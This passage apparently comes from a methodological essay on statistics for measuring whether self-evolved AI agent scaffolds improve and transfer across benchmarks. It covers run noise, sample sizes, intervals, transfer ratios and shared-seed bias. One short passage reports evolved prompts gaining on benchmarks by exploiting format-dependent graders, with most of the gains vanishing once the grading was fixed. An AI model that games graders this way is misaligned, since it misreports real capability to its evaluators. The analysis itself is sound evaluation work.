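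Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions even without run noise. The example assumes T = 1/9, so the true differences between the two models have a standard deviation of 33 points. Two scaffolds with the same model and mostly the same code should differ less. With T = 0.02 and no run noise, 175 tasks would be enough. But agents have run noise, which raises the number above 1,700 with one run per task.

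These calculations also treat tasks as independent draws. When many tasks come from one source, such as a repository, the gains on them may be correlated. In Miller's example of DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error of a single score. For a claim about new repositories, the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified may likewise be equivalent to far fewer independent tasks.

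Researchers should choose Δ based on the decision they face, not the result they hope for. Jarmak recommends using the smallest improvement that would justify deploying the new system and writing it down in advance. Jarmak also warns that experiments with low statistical power exaggerate the effects they detect. In the 89-task example with one run per task, a gain must reach 9.8 points to be statistically significant. If the true gain is 3 points, the test has only about a 9% chance of finding a significant difference, and any significant gain it reports will be more than three times the true gain.

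### What the run counts cover

Bjarnason and colleagues have the best data on how much a coding agent's score varies when nothing changes. Their ten passes per configuration covered three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings. The standard deviation between passes ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. They then calculated how many passes each agent would need for 80% power, using

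runs per agent = 2 × 7.85 × (σ/Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between passes. At the median, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting 1 point takes about 36. Multiplying the squared standard deviation by 500 gives a within-task variance of 0.11, close to the 0.10 assumed above.

The formula includes σ, which measures how the score varies on the same 500 tasks, but not T, so the run counts support conclusions about SWE-bench Verified but not about other bug reports. If T is 0.02, detecting a 2-point gain on similar new tasks would take about 41 runs of each scaffold instead of 9. No number of runs on 500 tasks would be enough to detect a 1-point gain, because the standard error would not fall below 0.63 points and the test would need 0.36. T may be much smaller for a very light edit, which would bring the run counts closer to the published ones.

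Large differences take far less repetition to detect. With the model Devstral-2 at its recommended temperature, one scaffold averaged 63.5% and the other 34.9%, so one pass of each would have been enough to tell them apart.

As Miller argues, lowering the model's temperature is a poor way to save runs because it changes what the test measures. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the noise between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to 0 lowered DeepSWE-preview's score in one scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%, while the standard deviation between passes stayed at 1.0 point.

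Mustahsan and colleagues made many more runs on fewer tasks. They tested agents that search the web on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require reasoning and tools, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which require combining several documents. In the main tests, each agent answered every question 64 times. They summarize the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

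ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance).

An ICC near 1 means that the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails the others. The within-task variance is the S needed for planning, and the published figures are enough to calculate it:

| Agent and questions | Accuracy | ICC | S | Questions on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GAIA level 1 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.054 | 11% |
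| GPT-5, GAIA level 3 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.094 | 19% |
| GPT-4o, GAIA level 3 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.044 | 9% |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 77.3% | 0.50 | 0.089 | 18% |
| GPT-4o, FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.74 | 0.063 | 13% |

GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions has the lowest ICC in the table and also the least run noise. It fails almost every question, so its results vary little between tasks or between runs, and most of the variance is between runs. A single pass on these questions is more precise for GPT-4o than for GPT-5, although Mustahsan and colleagues call GPT-4o's single-run results "essentially unreliable". They also advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too, but a scaffold that starts solving the hard tasks makes tasks more alike, which can lower the ICC even if its runs become no more variable. S is more useful than the ICC for planning a comparison.

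Their study also shows how much counting repeated runs as new tasks can understate the margin of error. One of their standard error formulas counts runs this way, and for GPT-5 on FRAMES it would give a margin of about ±1.5 points. The interval in their results table is ±8.5 points.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did many repeated runs of a single task, in which an agent had to improve the code that trains a model to predict late flights. The score was the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They ran six pairings of agent and language model 52 times each. Scores for the same pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two pairings using three runs each, the worse one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of cases. Distinguishing agents that used the same language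 model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the gap between their average scores.

These counts are higher than Bjarnason and colleagues' partly because there is only one task, so run noise can't average out across tasks. T can't be estimated from one task either, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka say that designs with many tasks answer a different question. They did check their results on new data, though. The agents tuned their code on 2006 flights, and the main scores also came from that year. When the researchers retrained the same programs and scored them on 2007 flights, only a third of the gain over the starting code remained. Switching to a larger language model raised the score by 0.0091 on the 2006 flights but by only 0.0027 on the 2007 flights. The 52 runs measured the effect precisely on the 2006 flights, but that estimate was a poor guide to its size a year later.

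### Intervals for small benchmarks

The calculations so far assume that the average score follows a normal distribution. The central limit theorem justifies this for large samples, and Miller recommends using it to compute standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many benchmarks now have only tens or hundreds of tasks. In simulations with 100 tasks, the usual 95% interval contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer tasks. Miller and Bowyer et al. agree that the theorem is adequate for benchmarks with thousands of tasks, so they disagree mostly about benchmarks of the size used to test agents.

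The usual interval for a success rate p̂ is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). When p̂ is close to 0 or 1, the estimated standard error becomes too small, and the interval may extend below 0% or above 100%. If the agent solves every task, the interval shrinks to a single point. There are three common alternatives:

- The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors. It calculates the standard error from p instead of the observed score, so it can't shrink to a point.
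- The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the binomial distribution directly. It excludes a rate only if a result at least as far out in the same direction would have a probability below 2.5%.
- The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all rates are equally likely. After s successes in n tasks, the rate has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval contains its middle 95%.

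In the RSIHub experiments, the unmodified coding agent Codex solved 3 of 27 sealed banking tasks. The second column adds a hypothetical agent that solves 20 of 20 tasks.

| 95% interval | 3 of 27 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.7% to 23.0% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 3.9% to 28.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Exact | 2.4% to 29.2% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 4.0% to 28.2% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The Wilson and Bayesian intervals are almost identical, and the exact interval is slightly wider. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval, because the exact interval is wider than necessary and covers the true rate more often than its nominal level. Their main simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method, since it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian interval's coverage generally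 did not fall below that of the normal interval.

All these intervals describe one scaffold with one run per task. For the gain between two scaffolds, Bowyer and colleagues found that both normal and bootstrap intervals were too narrow on small sets of tasks. They recommend a Bayesian model that estimates the two scaffolds' success rates together with the correlation between their outcomes, and they provide code for it. The correction is small in the earlier invented example, where 18 of 89 outcomes changed, but it matters more when few outcomes change. If two scaffolds get identical results on all 20 tasks of a small sealed set, the normal interval for the gain runs from 0 to 0. But if their outcomes differed on 13.9% of all tasks of this kind, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no differences among 20 tasks. The results therefore can't rule out a gain or loss of more than 10 points.

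### Reporting a null result

A report of "no difference" can mean that the gain is close to zero or that the test was too small to detect a gain. An interval for the gain helps distinguish the two, especially alongside an equivalence margin, the largest difference the researchers would consider unimportant. They have to choose the margin before seeing the results.

The usual equivalence test checks whether the 90% interval for the gain lies entirely within the margin. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a gain larger than the margin and one to rule out a loss larger than it. If the interval extends past the margin and includes zero, the result is inconclusive. To show only that the evolved scaffold's gain is too small to justify adopting it, it is enough for the upper end of the interval to be below the margin.

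The earlier test of harness evolution on 34 sealed tasks is inconclusive at a margin of 3 points. The average change was −0.1 points, and its 90% interval extends 4 to 5 points on either side, even if the claim is limited to those tasks.

Jarmak describes a more informative comparison. One configuration of a coding agent led another by 5.4 points on five tasks, largely because of a single low score. After three fresh runs of each configuration, the lead was 0.35 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to +0.74. The 90% interval, calculated from the same figures, is about 0.04 to 0.66 points. This is within a margin of 1 point, so by that standard the two configurations are equivalent on these tasks, and Jarmak limits the conclusion to them. The interval depends on the assumption that the five differences are roughly normal, and five are too few to check it.

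When an interval is inconclusive, Jarmak advises against calculating the test's power from the observed gain, because this reuses the same noisy result. The minimum detectable gain, calculated from the planned number of tasks and runs, is more informative.

Showing that two scaffolds perform equally well within a given margin takes at least as many tasks as detecting a gain the size of that margin. If the true gain is zero and 20% of tasks change outcome between single runs, about 690 tasks are needed for an 80% chance of showing that the gain is within 5 points of zero. A margin of 3 points requires about 1,900.

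## Transfer ratios and plots of one gain against another

The transfer ratio is the gain on the target benchmark divided by the gain on the source benchmark. RRSI's gains were 6.0 points on the source and 1.8 on the target, a ratio of 0.3, so one might say that 30% of the improvement carried over.

A scatter plot can show the same comparison for several evolved scaffolds. Each dot is a scaffold, with its source gain on the horizontal axis and its transfer gain on the vertical axis, and the seed is at the origin. A scaffold on the diagonal gained equally on both benchmarks. The transfer ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to a scaffold's dot.

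The slope of a line fitted through all the dots estimates how many extra points of transfer gain come with each extra point of source gain. The intercept is the predicted transfer gain for a scaffold with no source gain. If the intercept isn't zero, the predicted ratio of transfer gain to source gain changes along the line. For example, with an intercept of 2 and a slope of 0.2, the predicted ratio is 1.2 for a scaffold with a source gain of 2 points and 0.4 for one with a source gain of 10 points.

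### Differences, ratios and accuracy plots

The transfer ratio doesn't appear to have a standard definition in research on evolved scaffolds. The main measure in *EvoAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for self-evolving agents, is an "average transfer gain", which is a difference. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses a difference, but to rate the part of the system that writes the edits. For its measure, improvement@k, a fixed editing agent generates up to k new versions of a task-solving agent. Improvement@k is the test score of the version with the best validation score, minus the starting agent's test score.

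This measure can be high even when the transfer ratio is zero. Zhang and colleagues evolved hyperagents, which combine a task agent and an editing agent in one program, on paper review and robotics tasks, then tested them on grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The transferred agents scored 0.0, the same as the original agent, so their transfer gain as frozen scaffolds was zero. But after 50 rounds of editing, they had produced graders with a median test score of 0.630, while the original editing agent still had a median of 0.0. The hyperagents had become better at improving a task agent without becoming better at the new task. The starting agents scored zero because their answers were in the wrong format, so part of the 0.630 came from learning the correct one.

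Plots of one score against another have a longer history in image classification. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, such as photos from cameras in new locations. On many pairs of datasets, the points formed nearly straight lines. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, a line explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected test set. The lines usually lay off the diagonal, but accuracy on shifted data was still predictable from accuracy on familiar data, even where it was lower.

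Accuracy on familiar data did not always predict accuracy on shifted data. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on a new one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reported cases, on Camelyon17 and four of five other datasets, where models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the correlation.

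Even the straight lines are weak evidence that scaffold gains would follow a similar pattern, because these plots show accuracies rather than gains. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, so their accuracies differed by far more than the measurement error. Gains from evolving one scaffold often differ by only a few points. If the true gains and the measurement errors both have a standard deviation of 2 points on each benchmark, the measured gains will have a correlation of only about 0.5 on average, even if the true gains are perfectly correlated.

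### Fieller's interval

Suppose an evolved scaffold gains 6 points on the source benchmark and 3 on the target, each with a standard error of 3 points, which is about the precision of TransHarness's gain on DeepSWE. The transfer ratio is 0.5, and the usual approximation for the error of a ratio gives a 95% interval from −0.6 to 1.6. That approximation is reliable only if the denominator is many standard errors from zero, and here it is only two.

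A method by the statistician Edgar Fieller does not need this condition. It goes through every possible ratio ρ and asks whether the data are compatible with it. If ρ is the true ratio, the transfer gain minus ρ times the source gain should be zero apart from measurement error. The interval therefore contains every ρ for which

(y − ρx)² ≤ 1.96² × (σ_y² + ρ²σ_x²),

where x and y are the measured source and transfer gains and σ_x and σ_y are their standard errors. This assumes that the two errors are independent, which is reasonable if the benchmarks had separate runs. With the numbers above, the condition becomes

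(3 − 6ρ)² ≤ 34.6 × (1 + ρ²), or 1.43ρ² − 36ρ − 25.6 ≤ 0,

and the interval runs from about −0.7 to 26.

The upper end is so high because the true source gain could be close to zero, and dividing 3 points by a tiny number gives a huge ratio. If the measured source gain were 5 points instead of 6, the condition would hold for every ρ, so the data would not rule out any ratio. A Fieller interval has two finite ends only when the source gain is statistically significant. Halving both standard errors in the example narrows the interval to 0.01–1.3, which still ranges from almost no transfer to full transfer.

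The same problem affects the earlier comparison of HarnessCompass, which kept about three quarters of its gain on held-out tasks, with AHE, which kept a third. The denominators of these ratios are gains of 12 and 9 points on only 50 search tasks. If 20% of tasks change outcome between single passes, each of those gains has a standard error of about 6 points, so HarnessCompass's gain is barely significant and AHE's isn't significant. The held-out gains, 8.8 and 3.1 points on 450 tasks, are a much better basis for comparing the two methods.

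Some published results have denominators even closer to zero. In *RecurSciBench*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) evolved four research agents on scientific data tasks and tested them on 20 new tasks from four fields. After evolving on chemistry tasks, one agent, EvoScientist, gained 0.21% on new chemistry tasks and 7.28% on physics tasks, a ratio of about 35. Whether the chemistry figure is positive depends on the averaging method. Xu and colleagues average the percentage change over tasks, which gives more weight to tasks with a low initial score. The plain average score on the chemistry tasks fell slightly, from 0.5008 to 0.5001.

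### Sixteen evolved agents on two new benchmarks

The largest set of paired gains comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, a follow-up to the RSIHub experiments. They used the same four methods and the same two seed scaffolds, again with GPT-5.4. The search could rewrite MiniSWE's internal code, but with Codex it could change only the prompts, skills, settings and surrounding code. For each pairing of method and scaffold, they ran one search on τ³ Banking and one on Terminal-Bench 2, producing sixteen evolved agents.

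Wang and colleagues froze these agents and ran them and their seeds eight times on every task. They then tested the banking agents on τ²-bench, which has 278 customer-service tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms, and the terminal agents on the 113 programming tasks of DeepSWE v1.1. An adapter translated messages and tool calls for τ²-bench, but all agents built on a given scaffold used the same adapter, and the evolved instructions stayed unchanged.

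The table gives the changes in Avg@8. The 95% margins on the source gains are calculated from the published variation between passes and cover only run-to-run noise.

| Search → test | Scaffold | Method | Source gain | Transfer gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³ Banking → τ²-bench | MiniSWE | AHE | +5.4 ± 3.7 | +2.7 | 0.50 |
| | | Hyperagents | +5.2 ± 3.8 | +0.8 | 0.15 |
| | | A-Evolve | −1.2 ± 3.0 | +1.4 | −1.17 |
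| | | GEPA | +0.8 ± 2.9 | +2.6 | 3.25 |
| | Codex | AHE | +5.9 ± 4.1 | −1.7 | −0.29 |
| | | Hyperagents | +6.6 ± 3.7 | +0.3 | 0.05 |
| | | A-Evolve | −2.2 ± 3.8 | −2.0 | 0.91 |
| | | GEPA | −0.8 ± 4.0 | −1.4 | 1.75 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 → DeepSWE | MiniSWE | AHE | +4.4 ± 3.9 | −2.3 | −0.52 |
| | | Hyperagents | +1.8 ± 4.3 | −2.1 | −1.17 |
| | | A-Evolve | +2.1 ± 4.2 | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| | | GEPA | +2.7 ± 4.4 | −1.7 | −0.63 |
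| | Codex | AHE | +2.1 ± 3.0 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| | | Hyperagents | +2.7 ± 3.4 | +3.1 | 1.15 |
| | | A-Evolve | −2.0 ± 2.1 | −2.1 | 1.05 |
| | | GEPA | −1.8 ± 3.9 | +1.4 | −0.78 |

The transfer ratio can be high even when an agent got worse on both benchmarks. Codex with A-Evolve has a ratio of 0.91 on banking because it lost 2.2 points on the source benchmark and 2.0 on the transfer benchmark. Five of the sixteen ratios are above 0.9, and three of those divide one loss by another. A fourth, GEPA's 3.25, has a source gain of less than a point. Only the fifth, Hyperagents with Codex on the programming tasks, comes from similar gains on both benchmarks, of roughly 3 points each.

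Negative ratios are just as ambiguous. A-Evolve with MiniSWE lost 1.2 points on banking and gained 1.4 on τ²-bench, while Hyperagents with MiniSWE gained 1.8 on Terminal-Bench and lost 2.1 on DeepSWE, yet both have a ratio of −1.17. Averaging the ratios is even more misleading, because the mean of all sixteen is 0.26 although the mean transfer gain is −0.1 points.

For eleven of the sixteen agents, the margin of error is larger than the source gain, so their ratios have no finite Fieller interval. The other five had source gains of 4.4 to 6.6 points. Their transfer gains were +2.7, +0.8, −1.7, +0.3 and −2.3 points, which average about zero. This is fairly discouraging, because these agents had the clearest improvements to carry over.

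The scatter plot shows little pattern either. Across the sixteen dots, the correlation between source and transfer gains is 0.12. Even if the dots were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.40 to 0.58, so the data are compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction. The fitted line has a slope of 0.08, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.44.

### Points at different base rates

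In both the ratio and the plot, a point on one benchmark counts the same as a point on the other. But a 6-point gain from 20% to 26% removes 7.5% of a scaffold's failures, while a 6-point gain from 90% to 96% removes 60% of them.

Codex's seed solved 30.3% of attempts on τ³ Banking but 87.0% on τ²-bench, the other customer-service benchmark. One common scale for the two is log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out rates near 0% and 100%. The Hyperagents version raised the banking score from 30.3% to 36.9%. The same increase in log-odds would raise 87.0% to 90.0%, a gain of only 3.0 points, so full transfer on this scale would give a ratio of about 0.45. The actual gain on τ²-bench was 0.3 points, so transfer still looks weak, but not as weak as a ratio of 0.05 implies.

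Miller and colleagues applied a similar transformation to the axes of their accuracy plots, and the lines became much straighter. There is no comparable evidence about which scale is right for scaffolds. A study can avoid choosing a scale by reporting the scores on both benchmarks before and after the search. It can also reduce the problem by choosing a target benchmark on which the seed scaffold's score is close to its score on the source.

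A high seed score matters even more for Pass@8, which needs only one success in eight attempts. Wang and colleagues report that Pass@8 fell for seven of eight agents on τ²-bench and rose for seven of eight on DeepSWE, and they take this to mean that transfer depends on the target. But the τ²-bench seeds already had Pass@8 scores of 96.2% and 97.5%, so an evolved agent could gain at most 3.8 or 2.5 points. The seven declines were between 0.3 and 1.0 points, or roughly one to three tasks. The DeepSWE seeds scored 57.5% and 77.0%, which left much more room to improve, and this could partly explain the contrast between the benchmarks.

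### An inflated source gain

Selection bias inflates the source gain, which is the denominator, and so lowers the ratio. Suppose a scaffold's true improvement is 3 points on both benchmarks, but selection adds another 3 to the source score. The ratio is then 0.5 even though the improvement transfers completely. A method that tries more candidates tends to have more inflation and therefore a lower ratio, even if its scaffolds transfer equally well.

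In the sixteen-agent experiment, eight passes per agent dilute the luck of any single run, but the source gains still include the 50 tasks that guided each search. Wang and colleagues also split each source gain by the role of the tasks. These figures are easy to misread because they are contributions to the overall gain, so a small split has a small contribution even when its own gain is large. AHE with MiniSWE, for example, has a contribution of +1.2 points from the sealed banking tasks. These are 27 of the 97 tasks, so the gain on the sealed tasks themselves was 1.2 × 97/27, or about 4.3 points. Converting all the contributions in this way and averaging over the eight agents for each benchmark gives:

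| Average gain in Avg@8 (points) | τ³ Banking → τ²-bench | Terminal-Bench 2 → DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Search tasks (50 each) | +2.6 | +2.9 |
| Validation tasks (20 and 19) | +4.0 | −3.0 |
| Sealed tasks (27 and 20) | +1.1 | +2.1 |
| New benchmark | +0.3 | −0.5 |

Apart from the erratic validation results, the average gain shrinks as tasks get further from those used in the search. Some of the improvement seems to transfer to sealed tasks from the same benchmark, but little or none to the new benchmark. However, each column depends on only two seeds, and the sealed sets are small.

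Using the sealed source gain as the denominator would remove the selection bias, but it would also make the denominator noisier and often smaller, which would bring back the problem of dividing by a number near zero.

### One seed score behind several gains

The four agents in each group of the table share a seed, so an unlucky seed score inflates all four gains, as may have happened with Codex in the RSIHub experiments. The repeated passes on the source benchmarks show how much this can matter:

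| | Seed, first pass | Seed, eight passes | Average of four gains, first pass | Average of four gains, eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | 27.8% | 27.4% | +1.9 | +2.6 |
| Banking, Codex | 24.7% | 30.3% | +8.3 | +2.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, MiniSWE | 56.2% | 65.9% | +12.9 | +2.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Codex | 69.7% | 69.9% | −1.5 | +0.3 |

On the first pass, all four evolved versions of Codex beat their seed on banking, by an average of 8.3 points. Over eight passes, only two did, and the average gain fell to 2.4 points. Nearly all of this drop occurred because the seed's first pass was 5.6 points below its eight-pass average. With MiniSWE on Terminal-Bench, the seed's first pass was almost 10 points below its average. The largest overall gain Wang and colleagues report in the RSIHub paper is 13.5 points in single-attempt scores, twice the largest of the sixteen eight-pass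 gains.

Measuring every agent's gain against the same seed score can also make the gains seem consistent. Suppose evolution changes nothing. The scores of the seed and the four evolved agents are then five measurements of the same quantity. The seed has a 1/5 chance of scoring lowest, which makes all four agents seem to have improved, and a 1/5 chance of scoring highest, which makes all four seem to have got worse. The four gains therefore have the same sign 40% of the time. If each gain used an independent measurement of the seed, this would happen only 12.5% of the time.

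*Beneath the Surface* reports that all four agents built on MiniSWE became more reliable on τ²-bench and less reliable on DeepSWE. Given four groups of four scores and no real changes, all four scores would move in the same direction in at least two groups about half the time. On DeepSWE, MiniSWE's seed solved 23.5% of 904 attempts, with a standard error of up to 1.4 points. The four agents lost an average of 1.6 points, so a lucky seed score could explain most of the loss. The rise on τ²-bench is harder to explain this way because it averaged 1.9 points, about twice the largest standard error that independent runs would plausibly produce.

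The RecurSciBench results have the same structure on a larger scale. Xu and colleagues evolved each of their four agents six times from different source tasks and compared all six results with one initial score. EvoScientist improved all six times, while SIA-H, an agent that rewrites its own scaffold, got worse all six times. Xu and colleagues suggest that what SIA-H learned generalizes poorly. But SIA-H's initial score of 0.5178 was the highest of all 28 states in the experiment, so it may have been lucky. The six evolved versions averaged 0.5089, a drop of 0.009 with a standard error of 0.006. EvoScientist rose by an average of 0.005, with the same standard error.

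If an agent's performance had not changed, the six gains calculated from its seven scores would all have the same sign with probability 2/7, because they share a baseline. At least two of the four agents would then show this pattern about a third of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time if every comparison had an independent baseline. Gains that all have the same sign are therefore weak evidence that one agent learns transferable lessons and the other doesn't.

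Comparing evolved agents that share a seed cancels the seed's error. In the sixteen-agent experiment, 57% of the variation in transfer gains is between the four groups that share a seed. After subtracting each group's averages from its gains, the correlation between source and transfer gains rises to 0.32 (interval −0.28 to 0.74), and the slope is 0.14 (interval −0.14 to 0.42). Agents with larger source gains than others from the same seed may have had slightly larger transfer gains, but by less than one point for each extra point of source gain. This comparison can't show whether the agents improved over the seed, because it removes any improvement they have in common.

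### Successive versions from one search

Some plots would have far more dots if they included every version from a search instead of only the final one. Miller and colleagues did the equivalent for image classifiers by testing each network after every round of training. The dots stayed on the same line, which shows that longer training moves a model along the line. But dots from the same network are not independent examples of the relationship.

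Versions of a scaffold are even less suited to this treatment because each usually contains most of the previous version's code. An early edit that happens to help on both benchmarks raises both gains for every later version, while one that helps on the source and hurts on the target raises the source gain and lowers the target gain. Twenty versions from one search can therefore form a neat line that another search with the same method would not reproduce.

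Udny Yule showed in the 1920s that two unrelated series often appear strongly correlated when each value builds on the previous one. If the source and target scores were independent random walks, their correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.5, however many versions the search produced. For 20 independent points with no relationship between the two scores, the standard deviation would be 0.23. A correlation of 0.7 would therefore be unlikely to arise by chance among the 20 independent points, but unremarkable between two random walks.

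A plot of successive versions can still show when the source and target scores start to diverge. Connecting the versions in order makes it clear that they come from one search. A plot used to support a claim about the method should have one dot per search run.

### Showing both gains

The simplest alternative to the ratio is to report both gains with their intervals. For example, "6 points on the source (0 to 12) and 3 on the target (−3 to 9)" takes little more space than "a transfer ratio of 0.5", and readers can see that neither gain is certain.

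It helps to plot scores instead of gains, with source scores on the horizontal axis and target scores on the vertical axis. The seed is a single point, each evolved scaffold is another, and all of them have error bars in both directions. The slope of the line from the seed to an evolved scaffold is still the transfer ratio, but readers can now see that moving the seed within its error bars would change every gain at once. They can also see whether a target score is close to 100%. Scaffolds with different seeds or benchmarks need separate panels.

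Some claims do concern a share of the gain, for example that at least half of it carries over. Researchers can test such a claim by subtracting half the source gain from the transfer gain, which avoids dividing. In the Fieller example this gives 3 − 0.5 × 6 = 0, with a standard error of √(3² + 0.25 × 3²), or 3.4 points. The difference can be positive even for a scaffold that lost on both benchmarks, so researchers also need evidence that the source gain is above zero.

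A convincing answer takes a lot of data. Suppose the true gain is 6 points on both benchmarks, so the difference between one gain and half the other is 3 points. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, each gain needs a standard error of about 0.96 points. With the variances assumed for the earlier 89-task example, this requires about 490 tasks per benchmark, with each scaffold run eight times on every task.

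To estimate a slope over many scaffolds, the analysis has to allow for error in both variables. An ordinary regression line treats the source gains as exact, and errors in them flatten the slope. Run noise accounts for more than a third of the variance in the sixteen source gains, so the ordinary slope would be only about 0.6 of the true one. A model that includes the relevant errors has two equations for scaffold i with seed g:

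- measured source gain = Xᵢ + eᵢ − s_g
- measured transfer gain = α + βXᵢ + wᵢ + fᵢ − t_g

Xᵢ is the true source gain, and eᵢ and fᵢ are the errors in the evolved scaffold's scores on the two benchmarks. The seed's errors, s_g and t_g, are the same for every scaffold that started from it. The term wᵢ allows scaffolds with equal source gains to transfer differently. Repeated passes show how large the measurement errors are, and fitting both equations together gives an interval for the slope β that accounts for those errors. Deming regression, a common method for data with errors in both variables, leaves out wᵢ and the shared seed errors, so its interval would usually be too narrow here.

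The fitted model can't correct for a poorly measured seed. When several evolved scaffolds share a seed, extra passes of the seed make the estimates of all their gains more precise. For four evolved scaffolds and a fixed total number of passes, the estimates are most precise on average when the seed gets twice as many passes as each evolved scaffold. The seed then accounts for a third of each gain's error variance, compared with half when every scaffold gets the same number of passes.

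## Combining several benchmarks and several search runs

A study of transfer has three sample sizes: the number of tasks per benchmark, the number of benchmarks and the number of search runs. With enough tasks, researchers can show that one evolved scaffold beats its seed on one benchmark. They need several benchmarks to claim that the scaffold is better on benchmarks in general, and several search runs to claim that the method tends to produce better scaffolds.

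### Three sources of error

Suppose researchers run a search R times and test the resulting scaffolds on K benchmarks with n tasks each. The error variance of the average gain is roughly

τ²/R + ω²/K + v/(nK),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true gain between search runs, ω is the standard deviation between benchmarks, and v is the variance per task, including run noise. The table uses τ = 3 points, ω = 4 points and v = 0.12, which is the value from the earlier 89-task example with two runs per task.

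| Tasks per benchmark | Benchmarks | Search runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |

Adding three benchmarks of the original size helps more than using ten times as many tasks on one benchmark. The term for variance between search runs drops out if the claim concerns only one frozen scaffold, and the term for variance between benchmarks drops out if the claim concerns only the benchmarks tested.

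In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) estimated τ from 1,030 search runs of seven methods that evolve prompts, memories or whole scaffolds. The runs covered six models and four benchmarks. They tested each result 8 or 16 times to separate differences between search runs from noise between passes. The estimates of τ ranged from 0 to 12.3 points. With GPT-5.4 nano on SpreadsheetBench, for example, eight AHE searches produced scaffolds that averaged 54.8%, compared with 58.4% for the seed, and τ was 12.2 points. With that much variation, even a precise score for one scaffold would be a poor predictor of the next one's score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, most estimates of τ were below 2 points, and the noise between passes was larger, at about 4 points.

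### Counting gains with a sign test

The sign test is the simplest way to combine benchmarks. It counts how many gains are positive and ignores their size. If evolution has no effect, each gain is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the probability that all four are positive is 1/16. Doubling this to include the chance that all four are negative gives a two-sided p = 0.125.

| Benchmarks with a gain | Two-sided p |
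|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 of 6 | 0.031 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.070 |

With fewer than six benchmarks, the test can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 even if scores improve on all of them. RRSI improved on all five of its out-of-distribution benchmarks, which gives p = 0.06. Xia and colleagues repeated every search and again found five gains, but the ten gains can't be counted as ten independent results, because both sets used the same benchmarks and seed scores. Three of the five benchmarks also tested the same scaffold, which one search run evolved on the document tasks of Harvey LAB, so those three results aren't independent evidence about the method.

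The test assumes that the results are independent. If four benchmarks form two pairs, and the benchmarks in each pair share most of their tasks, the evidence is closer to two gains out of two, for which p is 0.5. Gains measured against the same seed score aren't independent either, as the sixteen-agent experiment showed.

Benchmarks with different tasks can share a weakness in their grading. Zeng and colleagues tested evolved prompts and skills on four question-answering benchmarks whose graders gave credit only for answers in a particular form. With GPT-5.6 Luna, all four scores rose by 7 to 21 points. After the researchers repaired the grading, only HotpotQA still showed a gain, of 5.5 points, and the other three showed losses of 0.1 to 0.7 points. Each benchmark had its own evolved text, so the study didn't test whether one scaffold transfers. But a scaffold that had only learned to give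 short answers could gain on all four in the same way.

### Pooling the number of solved tasks

The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test also uses the number of solved tasks. It compares the two systems within each benchmark and then adds up the differences, so it never compares one system's results on an easy benchmark with the other's on a hard one.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) used it and is a good example of how to report transfer. The researchers trained the weights of Kimi K2.7 Code by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and kept the scaffold fixed on each benchmark. The results therefore don't show whether evolved scaffolds transfer, but the statistical problem is the same. Training used 1,700 programming and terminal tasks, and testing used six outside benchmarks. The gains below come from the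 published counts.

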